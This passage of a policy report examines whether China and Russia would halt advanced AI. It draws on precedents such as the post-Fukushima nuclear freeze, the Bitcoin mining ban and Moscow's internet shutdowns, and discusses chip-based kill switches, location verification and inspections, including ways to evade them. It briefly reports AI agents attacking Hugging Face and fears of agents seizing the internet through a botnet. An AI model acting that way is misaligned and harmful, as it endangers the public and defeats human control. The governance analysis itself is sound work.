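The best Chinese example of a precautionary halt is in nuclear power. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Five days later, a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks at existing ones, according to Xinhua's *China freezes nuke plants approvals* (2011). The environment ministry then told nuclear companies to run stress tests on planned and existing projects, according to Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011).

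Premier Wen Jiabao stopped approvals of new reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, although nothing had gone wrong in China. The State Council said that all Chinese reactors were safe and that the leak had not affected the country. This is encouraging for AI, since the first disaster with an advanced model could easily happen in the United States. Chinese officials have already rewritten guidance in response to American incidents.

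Nuclear plants supplied only 2% of China's electricity, but the country was building 27 reactors and planned 70 more, according to Physics Today's *China suspends approval of new nuclear power plants* (2011). The freeze mostly affected the planned reactors. Construction continued at 25 already approved units, World Nuclear News' *Nuclear approvals get closer in China* reports. Under an equivalent policy for AI, the government would refuse permission for new training runs but let companies finish the ones under way, which would do little good if the danger was in a model already being trained.

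The State Council lifted the ban in October 2012, after about 19 months, according to Claims Journal's *China Ends Nuke Plant Ban Set After Japan Disaster* (2012). Under the conditions it set, China would approve only a few projects a year and only Generation III reactors, a newer type with stronger protection against meltdown, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. Yurman's *China restarts approvals of new nuclear reactor construction projects* (2012) adds that new plants had to be on the coast. This meant long delays for inland projects such as Taohuajiang and Xianning, according to Enerdata's *China will resume approval for coastal nuclear projects*.

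The slowdown lasted much longer than the ban. The Japan Times' *Forget Fukushima* (2015) reports that China approved two reactors in February 2015, its first new approvals in over two years, and that almost 200 proposed projects had been on hold since the Fukushima accident.

China does not seem to have lost much by waiting. It approved eight more reactors in July 2026, and its nuclear capacity has overtaken France's, according to IntelliNews' *China expands nuclear build as capacity overtakes France* (2026). Energy Connects forecasts in *China Approves 10 New Reactors in Nuclear Power Ramp-Up* that China will pass the United States by 2030. However, a power station is useful even if another country has more of them, so Wen could delay the programme by several years without worrying that a rival would gain a permanent advantage. A leader who believes in a race to superintelligence would have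 to worry about that.

### Bitcoin mining, gene editing and driver assistance

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the Chinese case most like halting AI by cutting off its computing power. Bitcoin miners run large numbers of specialised computers to process transactions and earn new coins. On 21 May 2021, a State Council committee on financial stability, under Vice-Premier Liu He, called for a crackdown on mining and trading. The government was worried about financial risk and miners' electricity use. In June, authorities in Sichuan province told electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days, and in September the central government banned new mining projects nationwide.

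The United States gained directly from China's halt to Bitcoin mining. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks mining, China's share of the world's Bitcoin computing power fell from 44% in May 2021 to zero in July, and the American share roughly doubled to 35% by the end of August. Beijing accepted this because it did not want the industry. Leaders therefore give up little when they halt a technology they think is useless or harmful, even if a rival takes it over, but Chinese leaders plainly don't think this about AI.

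The ban also shows that keeping computers switched off is hard. Miners resumed in secret, which brought China's measured share of Bitcoin mining back above 20% by September 2021. A cluster big enough to train a leading AI model should be much harder to hide than a mine, which can be a few shelves of machines in a warehouse.

The Chinese authorities acted even faster on gene-edited babies. In late November 2018, the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Within four days, the science ministry ordered a halt to his work. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. But the order stopped one small team that had caused an international scandal. China kept funding other gene-editing research, and no rival country was trying to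 produce such babies.

Driver assistance is a weaker case, because officials restricted it without stopping it. In March 2025 three students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using its driver-assistance system shortly before it crashed. The next month MIIT called in carmakers, told them not to exaggerate what such systems could do, and barred them from testing new versions on customers' cars through remote software updates without approval. It let drivers keep using the systems they had, a notable choice given how important electric cars are to Chinese industrial policy.

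### Russia's mobile internet shutdowns

Russia's shutdowns are more recent. Regional authorities began cutting mobile internet in spring 2025, usually citing the threat of Ukrainian drones. Drones can use mobile networks for guidance, so a shutdown may make them less accurate.

Estimates of the number of internet shutdowns in Russia vary widely with the method of counting. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* groups simultaneous, similar outages together and counts 57. UNN's *Russia massively restricts mobile internet across the country, citing security* reports a Ukrainian government body's count of more than 11,000 across 80 regions. Top10VPN puts the cost to Russia at $11.9 billion, more than half the world total for the year. That includes a rough estimate of about $3.7 billion for the slowing of Western websites, which leaves about $8 billion for other restrictions.

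The shutdowns reached central Moscow on 5 March 2026. Mobile internet returned on 24 March, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Internet Shutdowns Escalate* (2026). For nearly three weeks, people in the affected districts often could not use maps, taxi apps, cash machines or card terminals. Businesses lost 3 to 5 billion roubles in the first five days, according to The Moscow Times' *In Moscow, a Week of Mobile Internet Shutdowns* (2026). At that rate, the whole shutdown would have cost them about 11 to 19 billion roubles (roughly $145 million to $240 million). The State Duma also lost its connection for a day, and the presidential administration switched to landlines.

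The order for the Moscow shutdown apparently came from very high up. Sources told the independent Russian outlet The Bell that a technical branch of the FSB had sent mobile operators a map of the districts to switch off. Officers hinted that the decision had been passed down to them, Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin* (2026) recounts. One journalist reported that FSB shutdown orders rested on a secret decree Putin had signed the previous August, according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Passes Bill Giving FSB Authority to Shut Down Internet* (2026). Meduza's *Russia’s parliament passes law allowing FSB to order communications blocked* (2026) reports that a new law then obliged operators to cut services when the FSB demanded it, even with no alleged threat. Putin signed it on 20 February, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Putin signs law enabling FSB to order individual internet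 and mobile disconnections*, less than two weeks before the shutdown.

This short chain of command worked. An FSB officer could shut down mobile networks in central Moscow without a court order or a public explanation. It would be harder to stop an AI model, because a mobile network has a few large operators and known masts, whereas copies of a model may be on any company's servers.

#### Why the authorities did it

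Drone attacks are a plausible reason for the shutdown but probably not the only one. A source told the newspaper RBC that the authorities were testing a "white list" of approved sites that stay available during a shutdown, according to The Bell's *Moscow's not calling*. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) interprets the shutdown as an early test of a system for isolating Russia's internet. It also notes that the shutdown began within days of the killing of Iran's supreme leader, so Russian leaders may have feared for their own safety. Officials have also announced restrictions in Kamchatka, which is 7,500 kilometres from Ukraine and less likely to be attacked by drones.

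The motive affects how relevant the case is to AI. If the leadership was protecting people from drones, it accepted major disruption to reduce a physical danger. If it wanted to control information, cutting people off was part of the purpose. Either way, rivalry favoured a halt, because Ukraine stood to lose a means of guiding drones or of reaching Russians. Rivalry would instead discourage halting a leading AI model.

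#### What happened when people complained

Reuters' *Putin defends Russian internet outages as necessary for security* (2026) reports that senior officials and bankers lobbied Putin to ease the internet shutdowns. In April he defended the shutdowns, saying people's safety would always come first, but told the security agencies to find a way to keep vital services running. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Offers Thoughts and Prayers to Businesses Hurting From Constant Internet Outages* (2026) reports that in May his spokesman ruled out compensation for businesses. According to The Insider, public frustration was one reason the authorities' approval ratings fell.

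Putin kept the power to shut down networks but tried to make shutdowns less disruptive. He ordered the government and the FSB to keep health platforms, the state services portal and electronic payments available during outages, and to report by 1 July, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders FSB and Government to Make Critical Services Available* (2026). By April, the white list of services that stay available during shutdowns had grown to more than 500, according to CNews. Backup systems would similarly make an AI halt less disruptive.

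The white list is unreliable. In March even listed services stopped working in parts of Moscow. In October Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data centre in Vladimir and stopped it completely. Users reported problems with the company's payments, taxis, food delivery and smart-home devices. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports that one Russian said people could not order groceries or a taxi after the attacks on Yandex, because the alternative services were not on the list. Anyone who ordered a large Russian data centre to cut its power would face similar complaints.

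The shutdowns have continued. Pedler reports that a VPN provider recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, some lasting two or three days. One resident of Vologda said restrictions usually began almost immediately after a drone alert but did not always end with it. In October the authorities also said they might impose limits in central Moscow for two summits. Outages in Moscow and St Petersburg on 23 November had no known cause, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026), so they are not evidence of another ordered shutdown.

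### Dangerous programmes that went on

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Russian officials never named the weapon, but the United States said it was the Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, which gives it almost unlimited range. RFE/RL's *Putin Pledges To Perfect Mystery Weapon After Deadly August Blast* reports that Putin promised to perfect the weapon "regardless of anything" when he presented posthumous awards to the victims' widows that November.

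He kept the promise. Russia moved the tests to Novaya Zemlya, a remote Arctic archipelago, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. In October 2025 the chief of the general staff reported a successful 14,000-kilometre flight that lasted about 15 hours. Putin said in May 2026 that work on the missile was in its final stage, TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* reports. By August analysts saw signs of another test, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). The accident changed where Russia tested the missile, but Putin seems never to have considered cancelling it.

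The Soviet Union and the United States both worked on nuclear-powered missiles during the Cold War and shelved them as too hazardous, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. This is the most hopeful precedent in this section, because two rivals each gave up a dangerous weapon. But each could still strike the other with ordinary ballistic missiles, so neither lost much. A state could give up a dangerous AI design just as easily if a safer one did the same job, but it would find this much harder without a substitute.

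The Long March 3B rocket is China's clearest case of continuing with a technology after a fatal accident. On 15 February 1996, the rocket's first flight veered off course seconds after launch and exploded on a hillside near a village, destroying an American-built satellite. China reported six deaths, and some foreign observers suspected many more. Engineers traced the fault, and the same model flew successfully in August 1997. China had strong reasons to continue, because it wanted to put heavier satellites in orbit and win a share of the commercial launch market. The rocket later carried many of the satellites in BeiDou, China's alternative to GPS.

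China stopped flying the Long March 3B rocket for 18 months to fix it. A similar response to an AI accident would be to suspend one model, repair it and return it to service. That would count as using a shutdown mechanism, but it would be a much smaller step than giving up a level of capability while a rival pursued it.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Trigger | Decision | Speed and length | Main cost of stopping | Gain for rivals |
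|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot features in China, 2025 and 2026 | Exam cheating | Companies restricted them, probably at officials' request | Planned ahead; exam hours only | Lost features for other users | None |
| Chinese nuclear approvals, 2011 | Accident in Japan | State Council suspended them | 5 days; 19 months | Years of delay to new plants | Little |
| Chinese Bitcoin mining, 2021 | Financial risk and energy use | State Council committee ordered a crackdown | About a month to the first big power cuts; ban still in force | Loss of the industry | Large, but Beijing did not value it |
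| Gene-edited babies in China, 2018 | International scandal | Science ministry stopped the team | 4 days; permanent | One team's research | None |
| Moscow mobile internet, 2026 | Officially, security threats | FSB relayed an order from above | No notice; 19 days | 11–19 billion roubles | None |
| Russian regional internet, since 2025 | Officially, drones | Security services and regional authorities | Sometimes at once after an alert; hours to months | Billions of dollars | None |
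| Long March 3B, 1996 | Fatal crash | China continued | Flew again after 18 months | Heavy satellites and launch contracts | Foreign launch companies |
| Burevestnik, 2019 | Fatal explosion | Putin continued | Public promise after 3 months | A nuclear weapon | United States, in Moscow's view |

Leaders tended to halt a technology when they were worried about public order or a visible accident and thought they had little to lose abroad. Strategic value seems to predict the outcome better than the severity of the accident. China imposed a freeze after Fukushima even though the accident harmed nobody there, while Russia continued the Burevestnik after the deaths at Nyonoksa. Eight cases are too few to be confident about this, and other explanations fit. For instance, the programmes that continued were close to the armed forces, so their managers faced less public pressure than the owner of a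 power station.

Both governments have accepted a high direct cost (c in the decision model) when they believed the danger was real, so a high c alone does not seem to deter them. Putin accepted billions of roubles in losses and angry voters, and China delayed nuclear projects for years. The two governments have rarely accepted a high R, the harm from losing a position to a rival.

None of these cases closely resembles stopping a leading AI model during a contest with the United States. That would mean taking a company's best system offline, or halting its largest training run, for weeks or months while American developers carried on. The exam restrictions involved the right companies but did them almost no harm. Sichuan cut the power to entire computing sites, but the government was glad to see the industry go. Wen's nuclear freeze is the closest case, because he delayed an industry that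 China wanted, as a precaution after an accident abroad.

The record is good reason to expect China to respond quickly to a domestic AI accident like the earlier example of agents emptying bank accounts, which would be a visible failure and a threat to public order. The same is true of Russia, if the FSB could find the servers. The record is much weaker evidence about whether either government would maintain a long pause.

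### Halts that never happened

The known cases leave out most of the occasions on which a government could have halted a technology and chose not to. A halt that closes chatbots or cuts off a city's phones is public, but when a leader considers a halt and rejects it, nothing visible happens and the people involved have strong reasons to keep quiet. This selection problem affects what the known cases seem to show.

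Secret halts distort the record in the other direction, because a government might cancel a dangerous weapon without ever admitting that it existed. Suppose a government considers halting ten public-order risks and ten strategic programmes over several years, and publicly halts all ten public-order risks. If it also halts one strategic programme in public, its true halt rate for strategic programmes is 10%. If it halts five strategic programmes and hides four of them, the true rate is 50%, but outsiders see the same 11 halts in either case.

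So the known halts may cluster around public order partly because those cases are easier to see. The Burevestnik case is some evidence against this explanation, because Putin openly continued the programme after a fatal accident. But outsiders know about it mainly because the explosion was large and caused a spike in radiation. A missile programme that was quietly cancelled after a less visible failure would not appear on any list of halts.

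A better method is to start with accidents and look at how the government responded to each. For example, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, killing 40 people. China's high-speed railways were a source of national pride, but within three weeks the State Council suspended approvals of new railway projects and ordered safety checks. Together with the Long March crash, this fits the view that China pauses civilian projects more readily than strategic ones. A full study would need a list of all serious accidents in each country, including those with no known response, and would still miss the ones that officials hid.

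Evidence of a rejected proposal to halt a technology sometimes becomes public. Russia's draft law of March 2026 included a duty to suspend dangerous AI systems, which is known because the ministry published the draft before legislators removed that duty. Reuters learned of the lobbying against the internet shutdowns from a source close to the Kremlin. For AI, similar evidence might come from an engineer who asked to stop a training run and was not allowed to, or from an official who later described the meeting where a halt was rejected. Such accounts can take years to appear, and anyone in China or Russia who gave one soon after the event would take a considerable personal risk.

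## Fear of switches held by foreigners

When officials in Beijing and Moscow talk about a "kill switch" or a "button", they usually mean one that foreigners control, not a way to stop AI that has escaped human control. Their fear that foreigners could cut them off affects which shutdown mechanisms either government would accept, because some plans for an international pause would put controls inside chips that American companies design.

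### Putin's button

In his AI Journey speech in November 2026, Putin said Russia must not return to a situation "where a 'button' is pressed on us and everything stops working altogether", TASS reports. He thought it no less dangerous for outsiders to use software covertly for their own ends. Kommersant quotes him explaining that foreign partners had "simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult position. A year earlier he had ruled out "critical dependence on systems controlled by others", according to Sputnik's *Russia Cannot be Dependent on Foreign AI Networks, It's Matter of Sovereignty* (2025), so his concern predates the events of 2026.

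The partners left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended new sales in Russia within weeks. Most of the damage was gradual, because installed software kept running but customers lost updates, support and spare parts. Remote shutdowns were rarer. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. When the machinery reached Chechnya, the thieves could not start it because someone had locked it remotely.

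Bank cards are a better precedent for AI. After Visa and Mastercard cut off several Russian banks in 2014, Russia built a domestic system that has processed payments on their cards inside the country since 2015. When the two companies suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, their cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops. The domestic system removed most of the foreign companies' power over everyday payments, while the Russian authorities could still block an account or close a bank.

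### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's leading AI chips, made the H20 for China. It was slower than Nvidia's best chips to comply with American export rules. The United States blocked sales in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden ways to access or control a device.

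The CAC's notice cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check where exported AI chips are. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told Reuters that month that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

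Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that they had no kill switches either, and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, encryption hardware from the 1990s that the US government could unlock. Outside researchers soon found flaws in the chip.

The CAC's notice gave no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The regulator also had a commercial motive for suspicion, since customers who gave up the H20 might buy from Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker instead. But the fear had some basis, and Chinese officials could have held it sincerely even with that motive. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe American intelligence officers intercepting network equipment in the post and fitting it with surveillance devices.

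American plans have since moved closer to what the CAC feared. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, in a version that did not require companies to install tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

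The bill would let the American government locate diverted chips but not disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chips. But next year Foster plans to propose a licence that every advanced chip would have to check before connecting. That would be very close to the switch Chinese officials worried about in 2025.

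The case that the technology is infeasible has also weakened. The chip industry's trade association called the proposed mechanisms "untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips (SIA (2026)). But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the location requirement, though they never put it in writing.

Even ordinary export checks can look suspicious to a Chinese buyer. According to the Federal Register, an American rule of January 2026 requires an independent laboratory to review every shipment of chips such as Nvidia's H200 before it leaves for China. The review is meant to confirm the chips' performance, but it adds a stop where someone could tamper with them.

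### Two American cut-offs in 2026

An American government order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, showing how quickly the government could cut off access to a hosted model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no specific details of the security concern. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic.

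This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Foreign governments would also have been interested that some American users regained access before foreign users did. A few days before the general reopening on 1 July, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

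The suspension did little direct harm to China and Russia because Anthropic did not offer its models in either country. But even in Britain, a close American ally, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said it raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips, according to Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so they lost much less than they would in a cut-off from all American AI.

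The second cut-off affects China far more. On 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule on remote use of advanced chips took effect. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad, which let them use Nvidia chips without importing them. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its export controls, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

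A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines the speed and precision of a chip's calculations. The limit is equivalent to roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Developers use far more than that to train a leading model. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading one job over several buildings. The rule also covers Russian companies.

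The US licence requirement for remote access covers chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data centre later starts giving a Chinese company access above the limit, its operator must get American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already providing such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

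The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that, before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. How much of that computing power China loses will depend on enforcement. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

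These methods give the United States quite different kinds of power:

| Method | What it can stop | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell new chips | Some future growth in computing power | Chips already in the country |
| Restricting rented computing power | Large jobs in foreign data centres | Data centres at home |
| Withdrawing a hosted model | Everyone who uses it through the provider | Other models and downloaded copies |
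| Licences built into chips (proposed) | Chips the customer already owns | Chips without the feature |

Only the last would let Washington stop machines in a Chinese or Russian data centre without a cyberattack or a missile.

### How a chip could report on its use or limit it

The simplest feature checks location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it is within about 500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China.

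An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server. An offline chip sends no reply, so an inspector learns only that it needs a visit.

Knowing a chip's location is useful against smuggling but not much use for checking compliance with a pause, because the same building can train a new model or run an old one. To help distinguish the two, a chip could keep a signed record of how many calculations it performs and which other chips it exchanges data with. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data almost constantly for weeks. The records could reveal this pattern, although a developer might try to disguise one large job as many small ones.

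Other features would limit use directly. A chip could slow its connections if its owner linked it to more than a permitted number of other chips, which would prevent large training runs without affecting small jobs. A chip could also require a new digital licence every 30 days. If the issuer stopped renewing licences, all the chips would stop within 30 days, and half of them within 15 if the renewal dates were evenly spread. Disconnecting the chips from the internet would not keep them running, because they would stop without receiving a shutdown command.

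None of this would help with chips that companies have already bought without these features, or with Chinese chips unless China's manufacturers took part.

### Why a government might refuse

China cannot easily check that an American chip does only what its designer says. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors, and a hidden circuit could use very few of them. Even a chip with no hidden circuit can change after delivery, because the manufacturer can update its built-in software. One update could let a feature that only reports location disable the chip. Chinese leaders would therefore have to trust both Nvidia and every future American government that might give Nvidia orders.

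Location reports alone could be dangerous, because an attacker could use a list of the places where China keeps its AI chips to choose targets. This should worry Beijing if American strategists take seriously the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, including physical attacks on data centres.

The objection to licences is even stronger. Suppose Xi Jinping agreed that a pause was sensible and intended to keep it. If American-issued licences enforced the pause, Washington could also refuse to renew them during a crisis over Taiwan, and Chinese banks, hospitals and military staffs would lose AI systems that had nothing to do with the pause. Putin would presumably object for the same reason. But a government that planned to cheat would raise these objections too, so a refusal is poor evidence of whether it would keep a pause. Its response to methods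 that give foreigners no switch would be better evidence.

### Hardware that both sides can inspect

One way to address this fear is to let both sides design the controls. They could publish the design of a small security device and build it separately from the main chip, using older manufacturing methods, so that it is easier to examine. Each side could then choose devices at random, take some apart and install the rest.

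Nuclear negotiators have worked on a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's secret details. The inspectors had to trust the measurement, and the host had to be sure that the equipment was not a spying device. The engineers made considerable progress, but the governments never put the system into use. The problem would be harder with an AI chip, because the chip is far more complicated and inspectors would have to trust it for years rather than for a single measurement.

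Joint design also leaves a political problem. Somebody has to decide when the chips stop, and the rule for this determines who holds a switch:

| Rule built into the chips | Could Washington alone stop Chinese chips? | Could the system stop China if it broke the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| They run only while both governments renew | Yes | Yes |
| They run while either government renews | No | No |
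| They run unless both governments order a stop | No | No |

If only the United States and China control shutdowns, any rule that allows one over China's objection gives Washington a switch over Chinese chips, and the reverse is also true. This would remain the case even if the hardware worked exactly as declared. A panel of several countries could help, for instance one where three of five members had to approve a shutdown. But each government would have to believe that the other could not win over three members in a crisis.

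### Monitoring without remote control

Governments could avoid the problem by checking compliance without being able to enforce it remotely. Large data centres are the easiest to monitor. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips may use 140 megawatts or more, and satellites can detect the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Satellites cannot show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would have to go inside, check that the number of chips matches the records, and measure the traffic between machines. Barnett and colleagues rated such inspections as technically ready.

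Inspectors could also examine chips directly. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots on a random sample of chips matched it. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used for that run. The chips would need a trustworthy logging feature, but nobody abroad would need a connection to them.

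This would work only on chips the inspectors knew about. A government could keep chips at a hidden site, and each country would have to count chips from the factory onwards to make that difficult. Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets, so the two sides would have to agree on what inspectors could copy and take home.

Russia has accepted intrusive inspections before. From 1988, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. China, which has no comparable record on nuclear weapons, admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. None of these arrangements gave foreigners the power to shut down a plant, which is probably part of why governments accepted them.

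Inspections would be a weaker form of enforcement than chip controls. If inspectors found a forbidden training run, they could only report it, and the other side would have to decide whether to protest, impose sanctions or resume its own work. A government could also expel the inspectors. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, which had provided for up to 18 inspections a year. Still, an expulsion would at least be a clear warning, which is better than a chip control that China and Russia would never install.

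### What self-sufficiency would change

If China made enough advanced chips of its own, the United States could no longer slow the Chinese AI industry by refusing licences. American pressure may be speeding up China's move to domestic chips. After the November rule was announced, shares in the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell by more than 6%, while those in SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. The Business Times reports that investors expected demand for domestic chips to grow. Those expectations may be wrong, and China cannot quickly replace the best foreign manufacturing equipment, even with more money.

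China's leaders could still stop AI, whoever made the chips. They could cut off a data centre's electricity or order a cloud company to withdraw a model. They could also require Huawei to build a licence controlled by Beijing into its chips, and could inspect Huawei's designs much more easily than Nvidia's. But outsiders could no longer force a pause on China by withholding technology.

Russia is further than China from independence from foreign suppliers because it does not manufacture advanced AI chips. Open-weight Chinese models offer it some protection, since nobody can withdraw them once they are downloaded. But if Russia replaced American chips with Chinese ones, it would still depend on a foreign supplier for new hardware and updates, and China might then hold the switch.

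Backup systems that protect Russian companies against a foreign cut-off would also make a domestic shutdown less disruptive. They would help much less if the authorities had to stop all advanced models at once, because the backups would be shut down too.

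## What leaders have said and agreed about slowing AI

In 2026 the best-known calls to slow AI came from Americans who build it. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, adopted the phrase and proposed a plan. Chinese officials and newspapers responded to him within two days, and their responses are the best public evidence of how Beijing reacts to calls to slow AI.

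### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that giving researchers even one or two extra years to make models safer could greatly reduce the danger.

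His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check whether it follows its own safety practices. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

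China was responding to Amodei's proposal to develop AI more slowly, which is a much smaller request than switching anything off. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

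The proposal also came with conditions that China was bound to dislike. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supported measures against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs.

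### The Chinese reply

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of the technology. He did not say whether China was willing to slow down.

State newspapers were harsher. The Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). 14ymedio's *China acusa a EE UU de librar una "guerra fría"* reports that the Global Times editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. That accusation is only partly right. Amodei wanted the export controls to stay in force throughout,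 but he wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks could begin at once.

China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, described the support for Amodei from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk as a "coordinated play". Its editorial said the three men wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) added a few days later that the same companies were still expanding their computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. That is a fair reason to doubt their motives, but it does not rebut their argument, because a company can profit from a slowdown and still be right that its agents are dangerous.

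Guo's comments carry more weight than the Global Times editorial because Guo speaks for the government. An editorial in a state newspaper shows which arguments officials are happy to see in print, but it does not commit them to a policy, and the Global Times is known for its combative tone. A friendly answer was also unlikely because, a few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless.

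Chinese state media dismissed the call to slow AI as self-serving but did not deny the danger. The Global Times warned that excluding Chinese companies would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. The China Daily editorial called for cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed the planned talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. On the same day, TC260 published Framework 3.0, which warns about recursive self-improvement, also Amodei's first concern.

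### Xi on human control and Chen on American models

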